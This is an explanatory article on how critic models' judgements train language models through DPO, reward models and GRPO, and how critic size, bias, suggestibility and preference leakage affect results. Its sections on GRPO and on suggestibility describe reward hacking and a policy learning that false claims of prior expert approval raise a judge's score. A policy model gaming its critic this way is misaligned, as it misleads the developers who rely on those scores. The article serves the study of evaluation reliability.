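# Stronger Models as AI Feedback Critics: How Critic Quality Affects Preference-Based Fine-Tuning

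## How a critic model's judgements become a training signal

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning teaches it to do so, partly by giving it example answers to imitate and partly by using comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and an algorithm then shifts the model towards answers of that kind.

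The annotators used to be people, but now they are very often other language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such AI feedback as a default technique. It has spread in large part because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent.

The labelling model is usually stronger than the model being trained. Whether an even stronger labelling model would improve the results, and by how much, depends on the model being trained, the examples it imitated beforehand and how long the training runs.

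The process has four roles. The *policy* is the language model that developers are fine-tuning. The *teacher* writes the example answers that the policy imitates. The *critic* compares or scores answers, and its output trains the policy. The *evaluator* grades the finished policy and plays no part in its training. One model can fill several roles. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 as teacher, critic and evaluator. It still distinguishes the roles, because a strong critic can appear to help merely by making up for a weak teacher.

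Many authors call the critic a "judge", "annotator" or "labeler". More confusingly, "critic" in reinforcement learning traditionally means an auxiliary network that predicts future reward, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses "critic model" in that sense.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Take a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty. Before the policy learns from any comparisons, it goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The teacher writes answers to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to make those answers more probable. The loss for one example is

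$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces y in response to x. This stage can be short. Sharma and colleagues spent a tenth of their prompts on it and the rest on feedback, because in their trial runs performance rose quickly with the first examples and hardly at all after that. A frozen copy of the policy at this point serves later as the reference model.

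The question about the sea now comes up as a new prompt, and the policy produces two answers, which differ because sampling involves chance. Answer A explains in three sentences that rivers carry dissolved minerals out of the rocks and that evaporation leaves them behind. Answer B is cheerful and twice as long, but it wrongly attributes the salt to sea creatures. Both answers are on-policy, meaning they come from the model being trained. Some studies mix in answers from other models, and Sharma and colleagues paired one answer from the policy with one from the teacher because this gave them better results.

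The critic receives instructions, the question and the two answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ended the input with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=" and read the probabilities that the critic gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. They then reversed the order of the answers, ran the critic again and averaged the two results, because the order alone can affect the verdict. If the critic gives Answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Critics today more often write an explanation before naming their choice. Both methods produce a preference pair, consisting of the prompt x, a chosen answer y_w (w for "win") and a rejected answer y_l (l for "lose").

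To turn such pairs into an update, most methods assume a simple statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol ≻ means "preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. With human annotators, r stands for whatever people value in an answer. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes AI feedback as replacing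 the human probability of preferring an answer with an AI proxy. The hidden score is then whatever would account for the critic's choices, and the training algorithm has no other information about quality.

### The DPO update, with numbers

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without first estimating r separately. Its starting point is an objective that older methods share: make the expected score high, but subtract a penalty, with strength β, for every departure of the policy from the reference model. The policy that solves this problem exactly gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a normalising factor Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round so that it expresses the score through the policy:

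$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. What remains is a loss that needs only the two models and the critic's label:

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

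Here π_θ is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The log-ratio h(y) is the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference. The margin m measures how strongly the policy implicitly prefers the chosen answer y_w to the rejected answer y_l. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Each step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a strength proportional to β times σ(−m). The factor σ(−m), called the gradient weight, is large when the policy's ranking of the pair contradicts the label and small when it agrees.

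At the first step, the policy and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. Suppose that later in training, with β = 0.1, Answer A has a log-ratio of +2 and Answer B has a log-ratio of −1. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write A, and about 0.37 times as likely to write B. If the critic chose A, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, the loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.554 and the weight is σ(−0.3) = 0.426.

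If the critic mistakenly chooses the long, wrong Answer B, the log-ratios trade places and the margin becomes −0.3. The loss rises to 0.854 and the weight to 0.574, and the update makes B more likely and A less likely. The wrong label therefore gets about a third more weight than the right one would have. DPO gives more weight to pairs where the policy and the label disagree, and its formula doesn't distinguish a mistake by the policy from a mistake by the critic.

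Random labelling errors still do limited damage. If a share e of the labels on pairs like this one is wrong at random, the average push towards the better answer is (1 − e) × 0.426 − e × 0.574 = 0.426 − e. With one label in five wrong, roughly half the push is left. The margin m stops growing once σ(−m) has fallen to e, which at this error rate happens when m is about 1.39. Random errors slow the policy's learning and limit how strongly it comes to prefer the better answer, but they don't reverse the preference as long as they affect fewer than half the labels.

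### Reward models and direct scoring

DPO is the most compact of three common ways to train the policy on the critic's judgements. An older method first trains a reward model on the critic's labels. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit that number to the preference pairs with the loss −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)), where φ stands for the reward model's parameters. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting from the reference. The policy therefore learns from the reward model's predictions of the critic's judgements, which may add errors to those the critic made.

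*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced this approach as "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. The goal was to train an assistant to handle harmful requests well without human labels for harmfulness. A model generated two answers to each of 182,831 provocative prompts, and a second language model judged each pair by answering a multiple-choice question that included one of 16 written principles. A reward model learned from these labels and from human labels for helpfulness, and the policy learned from the reward model. Policies with too much of this training began to add stock phrases of reassurance to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

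Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels directly with human ones, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They used a large critic and a much smaller policy. On summaries, human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy to its SFT starting point 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a policy trained on human labels, a difference within statistical error. When the critic was the same size as the policy, raters still preferred the AI-feedback policy 68 percent of the time. The result covers only one task and one older family of models, but it suggests that a much bigger critic does not necessarily bring a much bigger gain.

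The same paper introduced direct scoring, which drops the reward model. One reason was that a reward model goes stale, because it learns from the early policy's answers and those answers change as the policy is trained. Lee and colleagues instead had the critic rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and weighted each possible rating by the probability the critic gave it. Direct scoring takes more computation, since the critic has to process every answer the policy produces.

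Many recent experiments combine direct scoring with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers, and each receives a score r_i. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes every token of an above-average answer more likely and every token of a below-average answer less likely, in proportion to the advantage. In the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the group has eight answers and the critic scores each from 0 to 9. They chose scores over comparisons to save computation: eight answers need eight scores, but 28 comparisons if the critic is to see every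 pair.

Under this formula, four answers with scores of 7.1, 6.1, 6.1 and 5.1 have advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A lenient critic that adds two points to every score leaves these advantages unchanged, because the mean also rises by two. Scores of 6.11, 6.10, 6.10 and 6.09 give the same advantages too, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up small gaps. When the answers in a group are nearly equal in quality, noise in the critic's scores can therefore determine the direction of the update.

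The routes also differ in how much they expose the critic's errors to exploitation. In ordinary DPO, the critic labels a fixed set of pairs once. In GRPO, the critic keeps scoring new answers from the policy, so training can reinforce whatever the critic overrates. Long runs have ended in reward hacking, where the critic's score rises without a matching rise in real quality.

### Four meanings of critic quality

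When a paper reports that one critic is better than another, it usually means that the critic has higher *agreement with a reference*, which is how often it picks the answer that the reference marks as better. The reference may be a set of human labels, an answer key or, often in controlled experiments, a gold-standard judge, a stronger model whose judgements the experimenters treat as the truth. Raw agreement overstates a critic's skill because random guessing would agree half the time on evenly split pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is how often the critic actually matches the reference and p_e is how often it would do so by luck alone. On evenly split pairs, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

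The correction can be larger in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges. The best judge on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, matched 84.9 percent of the labels but had a kappa of only 0.51. The percentage leaves out pairs people called a tie, which probably explains some of the gap.

A critic is *consistent* if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same pair again, and also when the answers swap places. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86 percent agreement between repeated verdicts of the same judge, with output randomness at a common setting, and 76 percent between different judges. Consistency is easy to measure because it needs no reference, which also makes it easy to overrate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) separates it from alignment with human ratings because a judge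 can be very stable and still match people poorly.

*Freedom from systematic bias* means that a critic's errors do not lean in one direction. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The bias was 0.19 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, so one position won about 69 percent of the time, even though the model's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable. A critic can flip its verdicts often and still have no position bias if the flips go equally in both directions.

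Bias matters more in training than its size on a test suggests. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, as in the DPO example, but a bias recurs in every batch, so more data reinforces it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels "low-noise and high-bias". Averaging over both orders removes most of the effect of position but not a preference for long answers, which would favour the wrong answer about the sea in either position. Length bias may be fading. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they tried only one set of instructions.

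A test on fixed answers cannot measure a critic's *resistance to a policy trained against it*. Liu, Shi and Sun explain the difficulty for reward models, and it applies to any critic. A critic's scores can be accurate on average over the test answers and still overrate some rare kind of answer. Because optimisation favours high scores, it moves the policy towards those overrated answers, which the test hardly contained. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that their critics' agreement with a gold-standard judge on a fixed test poorly predicted how well the critics worked in training. Resistance also depends on the policy and the number of training steps, so a critic that is good enough for a short run may not be good enough for a long one.

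### General ability and skill at judging

These four properties are distinct from a model's overall strength. A stronger model usually knows more and reasons better, which should help it spot the error about sea creatures. But judging also requires applying a given standard and ignoring order, length and format, and a model can be good at writing answers without being equally good at choosing between them. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models were better at generating answers than at telling good ones from bad.

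Targeted training can improve a model's judging without making it larger. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters specifically to judge, using examples that penalised sensitivity to order and length. Its agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6 to 76.8 percent. On the same test, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B, nine times its size, reached 72.8 percent, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached only 64.8 percent. However, Qwen2.5-72B was slightly ahead of the small judge on a second test, and both large models date from 2024, so the result does not show that a small specialist beats the best current systems. Lambert thinks leading models have had so much training as judges that most developers don't need to build their own.

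The tests by Norman and colleagues fit a middle position. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in their set, came first on two of three benchmarks and second on the other. The rankings of lower-placed models were much less stable across benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 at matching human preferences on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Replacing a small critic with a large one certainly changes the critic's general ability, but an experimenter needs to check separately whether its judging has improved, and on which kinds of question.

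## Direct tests of how well models judge

The simplest way to test whether a bigger critic judges better is to have each model judge pairs of answers for which the better answer has already been labeled, and count how often its choice matches the label. This doesn't require training a policy.

In an early test from 2023, Lee and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2, then Google's main language model, pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The largest model agreed with people's earlier choices 78.0 percent of the time, the small one 73.8 percent and the extra-small one 62.7 percent. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, the largest model contradicted itself by choosing the same position again in 18 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for the extra-small one.

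Accuracy rose 11 points from extra-small to small, but only 4 from small to large. Strong judges often score close together in later tests too, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test's definition of a right answer.

### What counts as a right answer

Human labels are the obvious standard for testing judge models, but people disagree. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had language-technology researchers label 400 pairs of chatbot answers without knowing which model wrote which. The two labellers who passed the quality checks agreed on only 66.5 percent of the pairs (a kappa of 0.48). When one good judge model scores a few points higher than another against labels like these, it may only be because its preferences are closer to those of the labellers.

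Other tests use questions with a checkable answer. JudgeBench, which Tan, Zhuang and colleagues published in 2024, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on problems in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. Both answers come from the same model, so a judge can't just prefer the better writer. The labels are much more reliable, but they cover only correctness, and people often choose answers for other reasons. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied which answers people accept on a mathematics question site. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unaccepted one, so guessing scores 0.5. Programs that checked correctness reached at most 0.55, while scores for written criteria such as rigour and brevity reached about 0.65.

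The order-swap test needs no labels, but a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass it. When a judge changes its choice because the order changed, most experimenters record a tie, which cancels the effect of position but also discards any real preference the judge had on that pair.

General benchmarks mix these materials. *RewardBench* (2024) combined pairs from ordinary chat, deliberately difficult chat, safety and reasoning. In its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), judges mostly choose the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The prompt for language-model judges, reprinted in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), instructs the judge to explain first, ignore order and length, and not declare a tie. According to *RewardBench 2*, high accuracy is necessary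 for good training but does not guarantee it.

### Model size and reasoning

Easy test pairs can hide a difference in judging ability. *RevisEval* (2024) reports that on the ordinary chat pairs in the original RewardBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 98.6 percent and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 96.4. On the difficult chat pairs, they scored 79.2 and 60.1. The value of a larger critic in training therefore depends on how hard the policy's answers are to tell apart, and an expensive critic isn't needed when one answer is good and the other is obviously bad.

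Reasoning makes a model a much better judge when the question has a correct answer. On JudgeBench in 2024, GPT-4o scored about 57 percent, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75 percent. The gain is probably so large because a judge that works through the problem can compare the two candidates with its own solution.

Reasoning helps much less on questions of taste. Lee and colleagues gained at most about two points by having PaLM 2 reason before it chose. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared four models at predicting individual people's preferences, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came second on one set of questions and last on the other. All of these models are old, though, and the comparison between GPT-4o and o1-preview doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

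Differences in accuracy between more recent models can be modest, even on checkable questions. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four judges whether an AI agent had completed its task, on about 980 tasks in software, file management, databases and web research. The judges could run code and inspect the results, and automatic checks determined the correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was right 76.3 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 74.7 percent, while the open-weight models Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B reached 72.1 and 70.5 percent.

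### When the choice of judge hardly matters

The strongest evidence that judges can be nearly interchangeable comes from Spangher and colleagues. In their system, a judge scores a text on dozens of written criteria, one at a time, by whether it meets each fully, partly or not at all. They then train a separate statistical model to predict from these scores which texts people chose. They ran the system with seven judges, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and kept everything else the same.

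The main comparison tested how well the judges' scores predicted which answers won a "bounty", a reward that users offer for a good answer. The AUC ranged from 0.700 with the weakest judge to 0.723 with the strongest on the mathematics site, and from 0.748 to 0.779 on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Combining all seven judges' scores improved on the best single judge by only 0.004 on the mathematics site and 0.005 on Stack Overflow. The best judge was Gemma 4 31B, a recent model less than half the size of the largest one tested.

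This result does not establish that any critic will do. The predictions also use features that a program computes without a judge, and those alone reach 0.691 and 0.738. Without them, the gap between the weakest and strongest judge grows to 0.070 on the mathematics site and 0.078 on Stack Overflow. The statistical model can also learn to correct for a judge that is consistently too harsh on one criterion, whereas a policy trained directly on that judge's verdicts has no such correction. Spangher and colleagues found that the judges often disagreed about individual criteria even when the combined predictions were similar. The study also excluded reasoning models, which did not fit its one-word answer format.

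On some tasks, a better judge would not have helped much. Five judges predicting which short stories readers had upvoted achieved AUCs between 0.619 and 0.660, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained directly on the readers' votes reached 0.79. Spangher and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge applying the same written criteria would add at most about 0.03, so most of the gap comes from what those criteria leave out.

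PersonaJudge points in a similar direction. The study collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators and asked models to predict whether a particular annotator would prefer A, prefer B or be neutral. It tested every combination of four models, four kinds of example from that annotator's past work, and four numbers of examples. Averaged over the kinds and numbers of examples, the four models were within 3.8 points of each other on harmlessness and 1.4 points on helpfulness. The kind of example made a difference of 4.8 points on harmlessness and 4.5 on helpfulness, and the best kind included the annotator's own explanations.

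On harmlessness, the choice of model mattered almost as much as the choice of examples. The experiment shows that telling a strong judge more about whose preferences to apply can help more than switching to another strong judge. But all four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier) were large and of roughly the same generation, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of replacing a large judge with a small one.

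A panel adds so little partly because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared four judges on 35 rating criteria. All four erred towards lower scores on 25 criteria and towards higher scores on another 2. If the direction of each judge's error were an independent coin toss, all four would err in the same direction on about 4 criteria, not 27. Averaging several critics' scores removes the errors that differ between them but not the ones they share.

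### Position, length and wording

Awuni and colleagues found severe position bias in four families of open models from 2024. The models, acting as judges, contradicted themselves on 55.4 percent of pairs when the answers swapped places, and Google's Gemma 2 did so on 78.8 percent. A judge that tossed a fair coin every time would contradict itself on half the pairs, so a higher rate means the judge is following the position. For Gemma 2, running every pair in both orders and counting contradictions as ties would leave nearly four pairs in five tied.

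The evidence on length bias is less clear. Norman and colleagues found almost none in their 21 judges, but Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that ordinary fine-tuning can strengthen it. They had two open model families with 7 billion parameters judge pairs of short stories at every stage from the base model through SFT and DPO. Length and the order of the stories influenced the later stages more than the base models. So the training that makes a small model useful as an assistant may make it a worse critic in these respects. Whether the same happens to large models is an open question.

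In the same experiment, changing one word of the instructions made some judges fail a simple check. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked each judge to choose between a story and the same words in scrambled order. Every judge passed when asked which text was "better", but every fine-tuned judge failed when asked which was "more creative", and one preferred the scrambled version 87 percent of the time. A benchmark score therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and a critic that scores well can still fail under the instructions a developer writes for training.

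### Suggestibility

Brown and colleagues then tested whether their judges would keep a correct verdict when told that an expert disagreed. They added a note to the judge's instructions saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached a conclusion. The note gave no evidence and always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without it. The table shows the results over all five datasets. The last column shows how accurate each judge would be if the note appeared only where it was false.

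| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% |

The most accurate judge became the least accurate. Results for individual datasets vary even more. Qwen3-235B gave up 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on one set of database tasks. Sonnet's good results call for some caution because Sonnet had produced the work under review in two of the five datasets and may have been more likely to defend it. On the other three, Sonnet gave up 21 percent of its correct verdicts and Opus gave up 40 percent.

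The judges often gave wrong verdicts even after checking the work properly. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had been moved into a database and wrote that the migration appeared successful, but then failed the work because the expert had said it failed. Brown and colleagues classified 67 percent of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75 percent of Opus's as cases like this, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then dropped it. Both Claude models reversed their verdicts more often in runs where they had investigated longer. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11 percent of correct verdicts on average.

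A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews cut Sonnet's harmful reversals by more than two thirds. But it also made Sonnet ignore reviews that were right, so the share of its wrong verdicts that a review corrected fell from 30 percent to 12 percent.

A policy in training can't edit the critic's instructions, but it writes the text that the critic reads. When Brown and colleagues placed the note inside the record of the agent's work instead, it had roughly half the effect. That is still a large effect if a policy has thousands of attempts to discover that claims of prior approval raise its score.

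### Self-preference and family preference

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers more than their quality deserves. This is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may well be right.

Awuni and colleagues dealt with this problem in a test of family preference, which is a judge's tendency to favor answers from other models in the same developer's series. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) each compared answers from all four. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0 percent of the available credit, with a tie counting as half a win, while the other three judges gave them 54.4 percent. The Qwen judge's family preference was therefore 7.6 points. The gap between its score for Qwen answers and its average for the other families (46.0 percent) was larger, at 16 points, but part of that gap reflects the credit that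 Qwen answers also received from the other judges.

The correction also revealed a bias in the Yi judge. It gave Yi answers about half the credit, which looked neutral, but the other judges gave them only 42.1 percent, so the Yi judge favoured its own family as much as the Qwen judge did. By this measure, all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average. The effect remained when human verdicts were added as a control for quality.

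An advantage of 6.7 points is large for model rankings. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard that Awuni and colleagues used for comparison, neighbouring models in the top ten were typically about 1 point apart.

Familiarity seems to explain part of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word or word-piece, and controlling for predictability shrank the family effect by 61 percent. This is a correlation, and predictability and the family effect could have a common cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that fine-tuning made their models' writing more predictable but barely changed how much the same models, as judges, favoured predictable stories. That preference may therefore come mostly from earlier training.

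### Preference leakage

Family preference becomes a more serious problem when models also train one another. A policy that has imitated GPT-4o's answers writes somewhat like GPT-4o, and if GPT-4o then grades it, the grade may reflect the resemblance. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

Three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a base model was fine-tuned on each teacher's answers. The experiment used base models because finished assistants might already have learned from one of the teachers. The teachers then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs on two standard sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

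Write W(i, j) for the win rate that evaluator j gives to the policy trained by teacher i. The leakage score for a pair of teachers i and j is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2}$$

where A_i is the average win rate that policy i receives from the two evaluators, and A_j is the same for policy j. The score is the percentage by which a policy's win rate rises above that average when its own teacher does the grading. Suppose that GPT-4o gives its own student 60 percent of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives its own student 60 percent as well. Each student then averages 50 percent over the two evaluators, its own teacher puts it 10 points higher, and the leakage score is 10/50, or 20 percent.

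The pair of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6 percent with Mistral 7B as the base model and 27.9 percent with Qwen 2.5 14B. If the students are equally good and there are no ties, a score of 23.6 percent means that each evaluator picks its own student in about 62 percent of comparisons. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4 percent with Mistral and 21.9 percent with Qwen, while GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero, at −0.1 and 1.7 percent.

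That last result doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair, because the score compares two evaluators with each other, and any bias they share cancels out. GPT-4o and Llama may give higher ratings to the same kind of writing, while Gemini favors a different kind.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the evaluator was related to the teacher, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral base model.

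| Relation between teacher and evaluator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the evaluator's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher had learned from the evaluator's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

In the two middle cases, a policy that had already imitated the evaluator wrote the training answers for a new policy. Nearly all of the effect remained after this extra step. Developers seldom disclose where their training data came from, so outsiders cannot rule out such a chain. The figure for the older series may be low partly because its evaluators, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were weaker judges and may have been less sensitive to style in general.

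Smaller policies showed more leakage than larger ones, perhaps because they learn a teacher's style more easily than its substance. Leakage fell in proportion to the share of human-written answers mixed in, with no threshold past which it disappeared.

The evaluators don't seem able to identify text from their students. When asked whether a text came from a policy trained on their own answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse. But a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82 percent of the time. In a later run, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style while keeping the content, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on more open tasks such as writing and programming.

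The most relevant result for AI feedback comes from a version of the test in which the related model supplied only preferences. The policy first learned from human-written answers, and GPT-4o or Gemini, as the critic, then labelled pairs of answers for DPO. The leakage score averaged 5.2 percent (7.7 on Arena-Hard and 2.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0), compared with 23.6 percent for imitation. A critic's labels transfer much less of its style than its own writing does, though this comparison rests on one base model and one pair of critics.

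Leakage of even 5.2 percent can distort a comparison between critics. If one policy were trained on GPT-4o's preferences and an equally good one on Gemini's, GPT-4o as evaluator would favor its own policy by about 52.6 to 47.4, and Gemini would favor its own by the same margin. An experimenter who used only one of the two evaluators would wrongly conclude that its preferences make better training data. More test questions would make this result look more certain but would not remove the bias.

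Li and colleagues tested several ways to reduce GPT-4's bias toward related policies. On pairs with human labels, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related policy than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 points at first. Adding an instruction about the bias did not help (18.3 points), while step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference to 15.6 and adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

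An evaluator from a different model family than the critic avoids a direct connection between the two, but the families may still share biases. Human raters avoid both problems. Sharma and colleagues had neither safeguard in the setup where GPT-4 was teacher, critic and evaluator, so leakage could have affected their results through the example answers as well as the preferences.

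## Experiments that vary the teacher as well as the critic

Many open chat models of 2023 learned from GPT-3.5's answers during SFT and then from the preferences of the stronger GPT-4. The policies improved at the second stage, but this is weak evidence for AI feedback because they might have improved just as much by imitating GPT-4's answers. Testing this requires changing the teacher, the model that writes the SFT answers, as well as the critic.

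### How UltraFeedback and Zephyr divided the work

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a widely used preference dataset, from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. GPT-4 then read the four answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for its scores. Cui and colleagues expected such feedback to improve as the labelling models became more capable.

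In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used these scores to turn the base model Mistral 7B into a chat model. They first fine-tuned it to imitate about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, using the highest-scoring of the four answers as the chosen answer and a random one of the other three as the rejected answer. Zephyr 7B scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times as large and was trained on human preferences, scored 6.86.

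Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways to see which stage mattered. The AlpacaEval column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5 dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5 dialogues, then SFT on the top-scoring UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
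| SFT on GPT-3.5 dialogues, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Imitating the best UltraFeedback answers made the policy worse, while DPO on the same dataset improved its MT-Bench score. (The AlpacaEval gain of 0.4 points is well within the statistical error.) Each imitated answer was the top-scoring of four random draws. GPT-4 was among the four for 4 prompts in 17, so it can have written at most about a quarter of the imitated answers. Because the experiment compared GPT-4's preferences with the answers of a mixed group of mostly weaker models rather than with GPT-4's own answers, it doesn't establish that preferences teach something imitation can't.

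### The design of the teacher-critic experiment

Sharma and colleagues compared three teachers on the same prompts. They kept about 46,000 single-turn prompts and their GPT-3.5 answers from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. They then had GPT-4 and Claude (both early versions from 2023) answer the same prompts. The policies came from five families of base models: Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek.

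With GPT-4 as the critic, the main conditions were these:

| Condition | Example answers for SFT | Preference labels for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 imitation | GPT-3.5, all prompts | none |
| GPT-3.5 imitation with feedback | GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% |
| GPT-4 imitation | GPT-4, all prompts | none |
| GPT-4 imitation with feedback | GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% |

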